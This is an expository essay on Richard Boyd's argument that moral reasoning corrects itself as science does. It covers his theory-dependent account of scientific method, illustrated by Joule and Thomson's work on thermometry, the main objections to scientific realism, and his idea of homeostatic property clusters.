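# Richard Boyd's Argument That Moral Reasoning Corrects Itself as Science Does

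## The contrast between science and ethics that Boyd set out to answer

Richard Boyd (1942–2021) was an American philosopher who argued that moral reasoning can improve its own results in much the way that scientific inquiry does. In both, he held, people's existing beliefs guide their methods, the methods expose mistakes in those beliefs, and better beliefs lead to better methods. The argument belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know. Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, remarked that his contemporaries tended to find moral scepticism irresistible, even if they were not tempted by scepticism about the empirical sciences. Boyd thought this difference in treatment was much less justified than most philosophers supposed.

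Boyd came to the subject from the philosophy of science. He studied mathematics and then philosophy at MIT, wrote a doctoral thesis in mathematical logic, and taught at Cornell University from 1972 until he retired in 2017. His argument became known through *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). In its notes he traced his interest in the question to the movement against the Vietnam War, and to wondering whether moral relativism played a progressive or a reactionary part in such movements; he thought it reactionary. He read an early version to philosophers at Case Western Reserve University in 1977 and wrote the essay in roughly its final form in 1982. James Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, calls it the "classic manifesto" of what came to be known as Cornell realism, a position Boyd shared with Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink. Cornell realists think that moral facts are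 natural facts, which people can investigate like other natural facts but can't define in non-moral terms.

The essay ends with an addendum summarising *Realism and the Moral Sciences*, Boyd's much longer expansion of the essay. That book seems never to have been published. A 1995 reprint of the essay still lists it as an unpublished manuscript, and the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Richard N. Boyd*, which runs to 2021, has no entry for it. That bibliography is careless (it credits Boyd with essays on Tocqueville and Locke by another Richard Boyd), so the omission proves little by itself. Boyd did develop the position in a two-part article of 2003, "Finite Beings, Finite Goods", but readers depend mostly on the addendum for the book's arguments.

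### Realism, constructivism and reflective equilibrium

Scientific realism is the view that science gives approximate and improving knowledge of a world that does not depend on our theories, including the parts of it that nobody can observe, such as atoms and electromagnetic fields. Boyd modelled moral realism on it. A moral realist in his sense holds three things:

1. Moral statements are true or false (or approximately true, largely false and so on).
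2. Their truth or falsity is largely independent of our moral opinions and theories.
3. Ordinary moral reasoning, together with ordinary scientific and everyday factual reasoning, is in many circumstances a reliable way of gaining and improving approximate moral knowledge.

Most of the difficulty lies in the claim about reliability, because someone could grant that moral statements are true or false whatever we think and still hold that nobody can tell which are which. Boyd's word "largely" allows for the fact that people's moral beliefs help to shape what they need and what makes them happy, an influence he regards as ordinary cause and effect. He does not claim that our present ways of reasoning about morals are the best possible, just as a scientific realist does not claim this about present laboratory practice.

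The rival view Boyd discusses most is constructivism, which holds that the beliefs, conventions or procedures of a field's practitioners make its truths what they are. Boyd reads Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, as a constructivist who held that the theories scientists adopt largely constitute the reality they study. Boyd's *Postscript* (1995), written for the reprint, illustrates his objection with the Geiger counter. The instrument detects radiation because the radiation ionises the gas in its tube, the ionised gas conducts electricity, and the circuit registers the current. This explanation relies on several physical laws, including the conservation of electric charge. If that law were true by convention, Geiger counters would work partly because physics professors profess it, and Boyd thinks this plainly could not explain an instrument's reliability.

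He sees a similar failure in ethics. When people meet a community that lives by other rules, they can ask whether those rules are in some respects better than their own, and replying that their own rules are the local convention doesn't answer the question. The ethical half of the comparison is weaker because it has no working instrument to explain and rests on the ordinary sense that the question is real.

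Reflective equilibrium is the mutual adjustment of particular judgements, general principles and background theories until they fit together. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed it as a method for ethics. Suppose two flatmates agree that equal shares of the rent are fair, then notice that one bedroom is twice the size of the other. Equal shares no longer seem fair, so they decide that each should pay for the space he has. The flatmate in the small bedroom has been using the living room as his office for free, and has always thought this fine. The new principle implies that he should pay for it, which neither had thought of. He still finds the principle convincing, so he changes his mind about the office.

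The flatmates have now revised a principle to fit a judgement, and then a judgement to fit a principle. If they went on to consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and what they know about rents and incomes, they would be moving towards what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the wide form of the method, in which people may give up any initial judgement. On the face of it, they need not have discovered anything in making their opinions more consistent. Rawls declined to treat the method as a route to objective moral truths. Ravish and Sirola, in *Can Social Reflective Equilibrium Delineate Cornell Realist Epistemology?*, quote him calling it "a kind of psychology".

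### The standard objection

Boyd writes that science appears to have objectivity, value-neutrality and empirical testability, which ethics appears to lack or to have to a much smaller degree. This difference makes scientific method look suited to discovering facts, while moral reasoning looks suited at best to organizing existing conventions or preferences.

Two physicists with rival theories about an unstable isotope can agree in advance which reading would count against which theory, and the counter will show the same reading whatever either of them hopes. Two sisters who disagree about whether to lie to their dying father about his prognosis can each test their principles against their sense of what would be right in particular cases. But that test is hardly independent, because their sense of what is right comes from much the same upbringing and tradition as their principles. Scientists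 from different cultures can usually agree in assessing evidence, whereas moral traditions go on disagreeing, and some hard cases never seem to be resolved. Anyone who believes in moral facts has to explain why inquiry into them goes this way, whereas this is what we would expect if moral reasoning only arranged what people already accept.

The contrast owes much to logical positivism, the movement of the 1920s and 1930s that took the testing of statements by observation as its model of knowledge. Positivists typically concluded that moral statements express attitudes and report no facts. Boyd thinks they mostly defended this view as the best explanation of the diversity of moral opinion, the role of intuition and similar features of ethics, rather than arguing directly that no observation could verify a moral statement. A. J. Ayer, who in 1936 made the direct argument against philosophers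 who believed in moral intuition, is an exception.

This history matters to Boyd's strategy because it shows that the objection resembles Kuhn's argument about science. Kuhn argued that because scientific methods depend on accepted theory, scientists partly construct what they study. If that inference fails for science, the parallel inference about ethics needs further support.

Boyd also lists challenges that do not concern method. One is that moral judgements seem to give people reasons to act, while plain facts do not seem to. Boyd grants that on his view a being could know the moral facts and be indifferent to them. But he suggests that in human beings, sympathy both shows us how other people are faring and makes us care about it, so a person who is indifferent to moral facts will usually be bad at recognising them as well.

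### Two ways of closing the gap

The positivists wanted a "unified science" that would treat all the sciences in one framework. Boyd wanted "unified knowledge", which would include ethics too, and he saw roughly two ways to get it. One is to argue that science is more like ethics than we think, because scientific beliefs and methods also depend on values or social conventions. Kuhn and N. R. Hanson, another philosopher of science, had already explored this approach. The other, which Boyd takes, is to argue that ethics is more like science than we think, more objective and more open to evidence.

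Boyd agrees with Kuhn that scientists never test a theory without presupposing others, and so gives up much of the picture of science that made ethics look bad. But he does not accept that these presuppositions mean scientists construct facts rather than discover them. He also thinks that the ethical case bears on the scientific one. Constructivism about science seemed to have an advantage because it could explain why moral and scientific reasoning resemble each other, but it loses that advantage if realism can explain the resemblance equally well.

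Several critics have replied to Boyd by listing ways in which moral properties differ from scientific ones. Ravish and Sirola answer that Boyd was looking for one method shared by two subjects, and that two subjects will naturally differ. Their answer works for some differences but not all. For instance, if moral reasoning had nothing that served the function of observation, the two subjects would not share a method.

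### The argument in steps

Boyd does not number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Scientific method depends on accepted theory throughout, and it is reliable.
2. The best explanation of its reliability is that accepted theories are approximately true, and that theory and method improve together.
3. Moral reasoning has the same structure: accepted moral beliefs guide it, and it revises them.
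4. Moral reasoning has something that does the work observation does in science.
5. Moral reasoning began with beliefs close enough to the truth for later inquiry to build on.
6. So moral reasoning can be a reliable, self-correcting way of finding things out.

Realists and their opponents agree that scientific method depends on theory, and Boyd can cite Kuhn and Bas van Fraassen in support, though neither is a realist in his sense. They disagree about how to explain the method's success. Boyd argues that if a method relies so heavily on accepted theories and still yields successful predictions and better instruments, the theories must be right in the respects that matter. In his 1990 essay on approximate truth, he makes clear that a realist must also show from history that recent science has progressed by successive approximation, though the approximations need not converge.

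In *Two Cornell realisms* (2015), Elliott Sober objects to the form of the inference. He would replace inference to the best explanation with the law of likelihood, under which evidence favours whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable. He concludes that Boyd's and Sturgeon's arguments for realism fail when restated this way. A realist may see no need for the restatement, but if Sober is right, Boyd's argument already fails for scientific realism, so he cannot extend it to ethics.

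Reflective equilibrium had seemed to distinguish moral reasoning from science. Boyd replies that the back-and-forth between theory, method and observation in science is itself reflective equilibrium. A scientific realist thinks that scientists discover things through this process, so the fact that moral philosophers use it cannot by itself show that they are constructing their subject.

Boyd saw that the similarity in form between scientific and moral reasoning is not enough by itself, so he also needs premises about observation and starting points. Lenman explains the need for observation with the example of a chemistry professor, whose hunches about a new hypothesis deserve more weight than a layman's because they rest on years of training in a body of theory established by observation. For moral intuitions to deserve the same kind of credit, something besides further intuition must keep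 them in check. Boyd asks what does this in moral reasoning and answers, "Observation".

A method that works by amending accepted beliefs has to start from beliefs that are partly true, but Boyd does not require much truth. Seventeenth-century chemists were right that matter consists of tiny corpuscles but wrong about almost everything else, and chemistry still grew out of their work.

Boyd also sets requirements about language, since people can learn about goodness by using the word "good" only if the word is connected with something. People must discover the nature of goodness rather than stipulate it. Using the word must give them epistemic access to goodness, meaning a causal connection that tends over time to make what they say with it more nearly true. Where a moral question has no determinate answer, the nature of the subject should explain why. To meet these demands, Boyd offers a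 sample moral theory, homeostatic consequentialism, which identifies goodness with a cluster of mutually supporting human goods and the mechanisms that sustain the cluster.

### How much Boyd claims

Boyd says he wants to show that moral realism is "plausible and defensible", not to establish that it is true. His benchmark is scientific realism, which many philosophers reject but few find incredible. He takes scientific realism from his earlier papers without defending it again. He also does not defend homeostatic consequentialism against its rivals, and calls his use of it a "worked example" that supporters of other moral theories could imitate. He discusses goodness but not obligation or justice, because he holds that a consequentialist derives those two from goodness.

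Boyd's argument also depends on assumptions about people that could prove false. He calls moral realism an optimistic position because his defence of it assumes that human goods mostly support one another and that we can get reliable knowledge of ourselves. He thought that if the basic goods conflicted in ways no social arrangement could resolve, some form of relativism would be the most likely alternative.

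Boyd is bolder in the addendum than in the essay. He maintains that, on all the plausible moral theories, most disagreement about actual cases comes from disagreement about non-moral facts, and he counts this as powerful evidence for moral realism whichever theory is correct. He made the detailed case for that claim in *Realism and the Moral Sciences*.

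## How science corrects itself, on Boyd's account

Boyd's argument about ethics rests on an account of science that he developed in a series of papers from 1972 onwards. He begins with theory-dependence, the idea that scientists' methods, measurements and judgements of evidence depend on theories they already accept. In his view, this dependence affects all of scientific practice, including how scientists build and read instruments, design experiments, choose problems, judge explanations and use technical terms.

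Boyd starts from the fact that the methods of recent science are instrumentally reliable, which realists and most of their opponents accept. In *Realism, Approximate Truth, and Philosophical Method* (1990), he calls methods instrumentally reliable to the extent that they tend to lead scientists to theories that predict observable events at least approximately.

### The cycle step by step

Boyd describes a two-way process, the theory-method dialectic, which goes roughly like this:

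1. Scientists use accepted theory to decide how to measure things. They trust an instrument because they have a theory of how it works, and they use the same theory to work out when it will mislead them.
2. They use accepted theory to design experiments. It guides their choice of which rival hypotheses deserve a test, and which disturbances they must guard against.
3. The results sometimes conflict with what they expected, and they revise the theory.
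4. They use the revised theory to correct their instruments and their standards of evidence, and then go back to measuring with better ones.

Boyd is most impressed by how scientists change their measuring procedures when their theories change. Physicists, for example, keep improving their detectors by redesigning them to suit the latest theory of electrons. We would expect this if the detectors detect electrons and the theories are becoming more accurate, but it would be odd if the theories were only devices for making predictions.

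Over many rounds, the cycle produces successive approximation, in which each theory corrects and extends the one before. Boyd doesn't think this progress is certain, because the cycle improves theories only if the accepted ones are already close enough to the truth in the right respects. Physicians who believed that illness came from an imbalance of four bodily fluids could have run careful trials and still tested the wrong things.

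### Why plausibility counts as evidence

Suppose that researchers give an antibiotic to a hundred patients with infected wounds, and ninety recover, compared with forty out of a hundred who took a placebo. The result fits the hypothesis that the drug kills the bacteria, but it fits just as well with the hypotheses that the drug works only in this city or only until next March. The researchers wouldn't test the last two, but they would check whether the patients who got the drug were younger or had milder infections, because accepted medicine gives them reason to think that age and severity affect recovery.

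Philosophers call a hypothesis "projectable" if it is a serious candidate for support by evidence. Boyd thinks that to judge a hypothesis projectable is to judge it plausible in the light of accepted theory. On his account, successful predictions give a theory significant support when the theory is projectable, the observations test it against its projectable rivals, and the researchers have controlled for the disturbances that projectable theories of the experiment suggest.

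If accepted theories were badly wrong, researchers would usually leave the true theory off their shortlist of rivals, and they would control for the wrong disturbances. Yet tests that rely on these theories work well in recent science. Boyd concludes that the accepted theories must be approximately true, so he thinks that if a new theory resembles them in relevant respects, that is some evidence that it is true. He considers this evidence indirectly experimental because the accepted theories had to pass their own tests.

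Boyd uses this conclusion to answer the oldest empiricist argument against knowledge of unobservable things. The argument compares two complete accounts of the world, one on which matter consists of atoms and one on which there are no atoms but everything we can observe happens exactly as if there were. No observation could favour one over the other, so the empiricist concludes that nobody can know that atoms exist. Boyd agrees that all scientific knowledge depends on experience. But he denies that two accounts with the same observable consequences always have the same support, because only one of them may be plausible given what scientists have already found out. An empiricist who doubts that past theories were even approximately true will not accept this, so Boyd still has to defend the claim that they were.

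Boyd thinks that removing a scientist's presuppositions would leave no method at all. Without accepted theories, a researcher would have no reason to trust any instrument and no way to choose among the endless hypotheses that fit the data. Boyd calls a method objective if it can lead people to discover a reality that does not depend on their theories, and he writes that scientific method is objective "precisely because it is theory-dependent". This holds only if the accepted theories are at least roughly true, since the same dependence would entrench a false theory.

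### Correcting thermometers with thermometers

Thermometry is a good test of this account because scientists had to rely on existing thermometers to develop better ones. In the 1850s the standard instrument was the air thermometer, which holds a fixed volume of air whose pressure rises as it warms. The maker marks the pressure at the freezing and boiling points of water and divides the difference into a hundred equal degrees. This assumes that equal increases in temperature produce equal increases in pressure. Mercury thermometers depend on a similar assumption about the expansion of mercury, and two instruments that agree at 0° and 100° can disagree in between. We would seem to need a correct thermometer already to find out which is right.

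The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, looked for a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, traces how Thomson found one in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, does work and gives out heat at a lower temperature. Carnot had shown that the efficiency of a perfectly reversible engine depends only on the two temperatures. But he assumed that all the heat passes through the engine, as water passes through a waterwheel, and Thomson's first scale, from 1848, kept this assumption. On that scale, 200° on the air thermometer corresponded to about 180°.

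James Joule then persuaded Thomson that an engine turns some of the heat it takes in into work. In 1854 Thomson redefined temperature so that the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a reversible engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. So a change in the theory of heat changed the standard for judging thermometers.

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Joule and Thomson used the theory to find another route to the new scale. If air obeyed the simple gas law exactly, so that its pressure times its volume was proportional to its absolute temperature, an air thermometer would match the new scale exactly, and air forced through a porous plug would come out as warm as it went in. Any temperature change at the plug would therefore help to show how far real air departs from the law, and so how far the thermometers were wrong.

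For *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* (1854), Joule and Thomson pumped air through a coil of copper pipe in a water bath and then through a plug of cotton wool or silk, and compared the temperature of the bath with that of the air leaving the plug. Their precautions show what Boyd means by theory-dependent design. When they opened or closed a stopcock, the temperature of the air leaving the plug fluctuated for up to half an hour after the pressure had settled. Although they admitted they could not explain all of the fluctuations, they attributed them mainly to the heating and cooling of air under compression and expansion, and to heat passing in and out of the metal and wood around the plug. So they took no readings until the pump had run steadily for an hour and a half or two hours.

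The air always came out slightly cooler than the bath. The table gives the averages from four of their series of runs. The last column is the cooling divided by the pressure drop in atmospheres.

| Plug | Pressure before the plug (lb per sq. inch) | Cooling (°C) | Cooling per atmosphere (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton wool, 191 grains | 21.0 | 0.108 | 0.25 |
| Cotton wool, 382 grains | 36.0 | 0.354 | 0.24 |
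| Silk, 580 grains | 54.5 | 0.707 | 0.26 |
| Silk, 740 grains | 79.3 | 1.110 | 0.25 |

Joule and Thomson took the figure to be 0.26° per atmosphere at 17°. They combined it with the French physicist Henri Regnault's measurements of how air expands and compresses, wrote an equation for real air, and calculated what an air thermometer would show at each point on the new scale. It would read 40.04° at 40°, 199.82° at 200°, and 299.59° at 300°. Between freezing and boiling, the thermometer's error was less than a twentieth of a degree. They also put the freezing point of water at about 273.7° on the absolute scale, and thought this might be off by two or three tenths of a degree. The modern figure is 273.15°, so their error was about twice what they had allowed for.

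They found the faults of the ordinary scale with thermometers marked in ordinary degrees. The reasoning works, although it looks circular, because the faults are small. An air thermometer at 20° reads 20.03°, so its degrees in that range are about 0.15 per cent too small. If the thermometers in the experiment had the same fault, they would mismeasure a cooling of 1.11° by less than two thousandths of a degree.

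Strictly, one correction is not enough, since the corrected scale might itself need correcting. NYU's notes describe how Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this. They wrote the law for real air as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, T the absolute temperature and φ a small number measuring how far air departs from the ideal. From Joule and Thomson's results they estimated φ as 0.001173(p/p₀)(T₀/T)³, where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ the temperature of melting ice. They did not yet have the absolute temperature this formula needs, so they assumed the air thermometer's reading was close enough. They used the resulting φ to correct the reading, and could then repeat the calculation with the corrected value. At atmospheric pressure and the freezing point, φ is only about 0.12 per cent. For a reading near 40°, the first correction is about four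 hundredths of a degree and the next is roughly one ten-thousandth of a degree.

Boyd calls the relation between the old scale and the new one "mutual ratification", though he does not use thermometers as an example. Scientists accept a new theory partly because it preserves key features of the old one, and the new theory then implies that the old one was approximately right in just those features. Joule and Thomson relied on the ordinary thermometer to reach the new scale, and according to the new scale the ordinary thermometer was accurate enough for that purpose.

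The procedure could not have started from any instrument at all. Water contracts as it warms from 0° to about 4° and then expands, so a water thermometer gives the same reading at two temperatures. A physicist with no other instrument could not have told warming from cooling near the freezing point.

The example may support only the cycle, and not realism. Chang himself thinks there was no true temperature for physicists to approach. In his words, "'real' values only come into being as a result of a successful operationalization", which means finding physical procedures that give an abstract concept definite values. He can point out that Thomson chose his second definition partly because it would agree closely with the air thermometer, so their close agreement by itself proves little.

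A realist will reply that the remaining differences did not depend on anyone's choice. Joule had conjectured that the air thermometer matched the absolute scale exactly, but the air still cooled. In their 1862 paper, Joule and Thomson reported that carbonic acid gas cooled by 0.0833° for each pound per square inch, compared with 0.0176° for air, so a carbonic acid thermometer needs much larger corrections. If thermometers with such different errors agree after correction, a good explanation is that they all measure a single temperature.

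Boyd also needs the word "temperature" to have kept referring to the same thing while its definition changed. Otherwise, Thomson would have changed the subject rather than learned something. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that the concept kept its identity through two radical changes of theory. Boyd would explain this by saying that scientific terms have natural definitions, which people discover and revise, and that the same thing kept regulating what people said with the word.

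### Corpuscular chemistry and the lucky start

Boyd's example of a sufficient starting point is the corpuscular theory of the seventeenth century. The chemists who held it were wrong about other things, but they were right that a substance's chemical properties come from the basic properties of its particles. This idea led them to questions that had answers, such as how particles combine and how one kind differs from another. By contrast, he thinks the half-animistic chemistry of the Renaissance could not have led to modern chemistry in the same way.

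Early thinkers tried to understand nature by analogy with the kinds of mathematical, psychological and mechanical order they already partly grasped. Chemists' corpuscular theory came from the mechanical analogy. Boyd says reasoning by analogy is not generally reliable unless people already have a good theory of which similarities matter, and these chemists had none. Their guess was useful because matter happened to be particulate and mechanical enough.

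He therefore thinks the corpuscular theory was the beginning of rational method in chemistry, not a product of it. There was no more general scientific method, independent of any theory, that could have led people to the right starting point. Boyd allows that historians may be able to explain why the theory arose when it did, but he denies that the explanation could be that people were already using methods as reliable as those of a mature science.

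Boyd's account conflicts with foundationalism, the view that all knowledge rests on certain privileged beliefs and on rules of inference that people can justify without relying on experience. A foundationalist will object that if chemistry began with a guess, later chemists had no right to be confident in what they built on it. Boyd answers by comparing scientific methods to the senses. A child can know that there is a dog in the garden without being able to prove that her eyes are reliable. She knows because they are reliable, which is a fact about the world that could have been otherwise. In the same way, he thinks, chemists gain knowledge when their methods reliably regulate their beliefs, even if no one could have shown this in advance.

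Boyd himself points out a weakness in the comparison. Natural selection explains why human eyes work, but nothing comparable explains why seventeenth-century chemists guessed well. They also had no neutral test for comparing their luck with that of people in other traditions. Their successors could only see whether the work prospered, which for a long time was a poor guide. Lu's *Handout of Laudan's "A Confutation of Convergent Realism"* lists early chemical theories of atoms among theories that were about real things but had little success. Boyd can accept this, since on his account the early stages of a science are unreliable. But he must then argue for approximate truth from mature sciences, where success is plain.

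### The argument from the success of science

Boyd infers that accepted theories are approximately true because this best explains why methods that rely on them work. His argument resembles a better-known one by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle". *New thinking about scientific realism*, an article in the journal Synthese, says that Boyd's work of 1971 helped prepare the way for Putnam's argument. Putnam starts from the success of science in general, while Boyd asks why using theories to choose and correct methods keeps producing good results.

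Boyd also thinks we need to explain why scientists in separate disciplines often reach the same answer without knowing they shared a problem, and why they can usually combine their theories when they later work together. There would be little reason to expect this if each discipline's theories were only convenient tools for prediction.

### Successful theories that were false

Larry Laudan attacked the link between success and truth in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, among them the phlogiston theory of combustion, the caloric theory of heat and several theories of an ether filling space. Some of their central terms refer to nothing. If false theories have often succeeded, he argued, the success of present theories is no sign that they are true.

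Boyd replies that a case would refute his explanation only if scientists judged theories with the deep and routine reliability of the best twentieth-century sciences, even though their background theories were so false that the true parts could not explain that reliability. He thinks no actual case meets both conditions. His explanation also allows scientists to have been wrong about the basic nature of what they studied. Biologists before Darwin thought an individual belonged to a species because of its own characteristics, whereas biologists now think of a species as a family of populations. But the earlier biologists knew a great deal about anatomy, behaviour and the distribution of species, and Darwin's contemporaries could use that knowledge to assess his theory.

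This reply depends on the idea of approximate truth, which means being right in the respects that matter for further inquiry while being wrong in others. Logicians have a general theory of exact truth but nothing comparable for approximate truth. Any consistent theory is true in some respect, so a realist who calls past theories partly true has said almost nothing unless she specifies which respects matter. Newton's mechanics, for instance, was wrong about space and time, but it identified quantities such as mass and momentum and was very accurate at low speeds. At the speed of the Earth round the Sun, about 30 kilometres a second, its figure for momentum differs from Einstein's by about five parts in a billion.

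But the realist uses present physics to pick out these respects, and a critic may suspect her of choosing whichever ones support her account. Boyd answers by comparing her position to that of evolutionary biologists, who have no formula that fixes in advance how much natural selection, chance and other mechanisms contribute to a given trait. They avoid inventing convenient stories by requiring each explanation to fit with genetics, geology and other independent sciences. Boyd asks realists to meet the same requirement. Much of the time, he says, scientists have already done this work, because the methods section of an ordinary paper explains why a procedure is accurate enough for its purpose.

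The theory of heat shows the limits of this reply. Carnot wrongly assumed that an engine conserves heat, but his result about efficiency survived, and Thomson based the modern temperature scale on it. A realist can now say which part of Carnot's theory was right and why it was useful, but Thomson could not have done so in 1848, when he relied on the false part as well. Kyle Stanford argues in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) that realists who defend past theories in this way can identify the trustworthy parts only in hindsight, so they cannot say which parts of present theories will last. I think this is a problem for any realist who wants to endorse current theories in detail, but less of one for Boyd, who needs to claim only that enough of the accepted theory was right for the methods to work.

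### Selection, circularity and unconceived alternatives

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen explained the success of science differently. He argued that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the theories we have are successful, just as it is no surprise that living species can cope with their predators. This explains why surviving theories have a good record, but not why they go on succeeding. If a thousand people guessed at share prices for ten years, a few would have excellent records, but there would be no reason to expect those few to do well in the eleventh. Selection also doesn't explain why scientists who let theory guide their choice of candidate theories so often have a good one to select, which is the question Boyd cares about most.

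Van Fraassen can answer that not every regularity needs an explanation, and that we may simply note that reasoning as realists do has led to accurate predictions and expect it to keep doing so. Boyd objects that this expectation is itself an induction, and that every induction depends on a judgement about which patterns are worth projecting. In science those judgements rest on theories about unobservable things, which van Fraassen does not allow himself to believe. He could justify the induction by an induction about inductions, then that one by another, in what Boyd calls an "infinite ascent", but each would be more abstract and less secure than the one it was meant to support.

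Arthur Fine objected to the form of Boyd's argument in his 1984 essay "The Natural Ontological Attitude". Scientists infer that atoms exist because atoms best explain what they observe, and anti-realists doubt that such inferences lead to truth. Realists defend these inferences by arguing that realism best explains the success of science, which is another inference of the same kind. Boyd considers the related charge that realists must rely on atomic theory, which is part of what they are defending, when they explain how physicists gain knowledge of atoms by describing how atoms affect instruments.

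Boyd answers that we cannot judge these claims one at a time. We have to compare whole philosophical packages, each made up of views of knowledge, language and causes and an interpretation of the best current science. The realist's package includes atomic theory as a true description, and her opponents cannot fairly forbid her to use it, because it is part of the position they set out to criticise. She then has to show that her package does better than theirs. Boyd thinks the empiricist package fails because of the infinite ascent. He thinks the constructivist package must include the doubtful claim that people help to determine what things can cause by adopting theories about them, and that it has trouble explaining why results so often conflict with people's theories. He says that constructivism is the harder opponent and that he is only outlining a reply.

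The comparison avoids the simplest kind of circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Fine's worry remains, however, because someone has to judge which package explains more, and anyone who doubts that explanation is a guide to truth will doubt that judgement too. Boyd's defence is therefore better at showing that realism is a coherent and attractive position than at persuading people who reject inference to the best explanation.

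Stanford's later problem of unconceived alternatives is harder for Boyd to answer. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, supposed that parts of a parent's body send out particles that form the corresponding parts of the child. He did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. On Boyd's account, scientists test a theory only against rivals that seem plausible, so they never test it against a true theory that nobody has thought of.

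Boyd's 1990 essay suggests a reply. If accepted theory is approximately true, the truth will probably resemble it, and scientists who explore similar theories will find one close to the truth. Science can then proceed by successive approximation even if scientists don't think of the best theory at first. But this assumes that the tradition began near enough to the truth, which Boyd regards as a matter of luck. The record supports him in fields such as chemistry, where theorists can check their ideas against many independent measurements. Stanford's worry is much stronger in fields with few such checks.

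### What the moral argument would lose

Boyd uses science as his example of a method that depends on presuppositions and still leads to discoveries. If the argument for scientific realism fails, he loses this example. He could no longer answer the objection to reflective equilibrium by pointing out that scientists use it too, because they might also only be making their beliefs consistent. He would also lose his reason for treating the intuitions of experienced moral reasoners like the trained judgement of physicists.

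The standard objection would also be weakened, because it contrasts ethics with a science that discovers facts. If neither discovers facts, ethics is no worse off than physics, though this does little to help the moral realist. If van Fraassen is right, scientists can know about observable things but should withhold belief about the rest. That would undermine less of ethics than of particle physics, because hunger, friendship and illness are much easier to observe than electrons. If Kuhn is right, as Boyd reads him, scientists partly construct their subject, and the obvious conclusion is that moral reasoners do the same.

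Even if Boyd's argument about science succeeded, it would not settle the moral case. Boyd and his opponents agree that scientific methods produce accurate predictions, and he explains this by the approximate truth of scientific theories. They do not agree that moral reasoning has been successful, so he needs some other reason to think that people's early moral beliefs were close enough to the truth to improve.

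## How moral knowledge is supposed to grow

On Boyd's account, moral knowledge is largely knowledge of what people need and of the ways of living together that meet those needs, and people get it from experience. A community has beliefs about what its members need, and these help shape its laws, schools and customs. By living under those laws and customs, people learn things about themselves that they could not have worked out beforehand. They revise their beliefs, change some of the laws, and learn from the results.

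Boyd holds that some moral lessons can be learned only under the right conditions. Eighteenth-century physicists and chemists needed financial support, good instruments and the theories of the century before. Similarly, he says, nobody could have found out how much people need to make and enjoy art until some societies gave at least one class the leisure for it. He also says that only the first socialist societies had begun to provide the evidence for judging what equality contributes to human well-being. He wrote this in 1982, and within ten years most of those societies had collapsed. By his own reasoning the collapse is evidence too, though it is hard to tell whether it counts against equality or against one-party rule.

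### The five conditions

Boyd gives five conditions that an account of morality must meet if a realist is to defend it in the way he defends science:

1. It must explain how people came to start with moral beliefs that were true enough, in the right respects, for later inquiry to improve on them.
2. It must identify what does the work in moral reasoning that observation does in science.
3. It must explain why moral properties such as goodness need natural definitions, like that of water as H₂O, and not definitions that people lay down.
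4. It must show that the ordinary use of moral words gives people epistemic access to moral properties, so that goodness itself has some influence on what people call good.
5. It must show that when a moral question has no definite answer, the nature of the subject explains why.

Nobody can tell whether moral inquiry meets these conditions without assuming something about what goodness is. Chonabayashi (2012), in *A Defence of Metaphysical Ethical Naturalism*, illustrates this by comparing two imaginary moralities. In one, people think right actions are those that accord with the will of a loving God. If Boyd is right that goodness is a natural property, they are mistaken about the basis of morality. But they also think compassion is right and killing the innocent is wrong, and because they believe God wants people to be happy, they look for rules that help people. In the other, people try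 to obey an evil demon and think dishonesty is right, so they have almost no true moral beliefs to start from. We can say that the believers in God made the better start only because we already have some idea of what is good for people.

A scientific realist is in the same position, since she uses modern chemistry to explain why the corpuscular theory was a good start. Boyd therefore needs his sample moral theory, homeostatic consequentialism, which depends on an idea he took from the philosophy of language and adapted to the sciences.

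### Homeostatic property clusters

Physiologists use "homeostasis" for the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady, for instance by sweating when it gets hot. A homeostatic property cluster is a group of properties that tend to occur together because they support one another or because the same mechanisms sustain them.

One of Boyd's examples is health. Healthy people tend to sleep well, eat well, recover quickly from infections and have the energy to exercise. These properties help produce one another, and the heart, kidneys and immune system help sustain them all. None is strictly necessary, since a woman with hay fever may sleep badly in June and still be healthy. Medical researchers have to find out which properties belong in the cluster. High blood pressure, for example, usually causes no symptoms, so people had no reason to think of it as ill health until physicians could measure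 it and follow what happened to those who had it.

Some questions about health have no answer. A marathon runner with diabetes may be neither more nor less healthy than an office worker who has no illness but can't run for a bus. Boyd argues that a sharper definition would not help. If researchers comparing two treatments had to rank every patient by health, they would need a rule for the doubtful cases, and they would try to choose one that didn't favour either treatment. But scientists want their categories to favour some conclusions over others. The category "measles" is useful because it leads a physician to expect the next case to go like the last. A rule that researchers choose for its neutrality cannot guide expectations in this way, so it is a convention and not a discovery about health.

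Biological species are Boyd's other main example. Blackbirds resemble one another in size, song, diet and nest-building, and some biologists think that interbreeding keeps them alike by spreading genes through the population. An albino blackbird is still a blackbird. When one species splits into two, some populations in between must belong clearly to neither, and drawing a sharp line through them would hide the variation that evolution works on. Boyd later added that a species can keep its identity while its characteristics change. He thinks the same is true of goodness, so the properties in the cluster could change over time while the word "good" kept its definition.

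Philosophers of biology have taken up the idea, and others have extended it to medicine. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, argues that a disease is a cluster of features that occur together because a single underlying process produces them. In type 1 diabetes, for example, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, which accounts for the thirst, the weight loss and the response to insulin injections. Boyd's human goods would have to be a looser cluster, because he does not think any one process produces them all.

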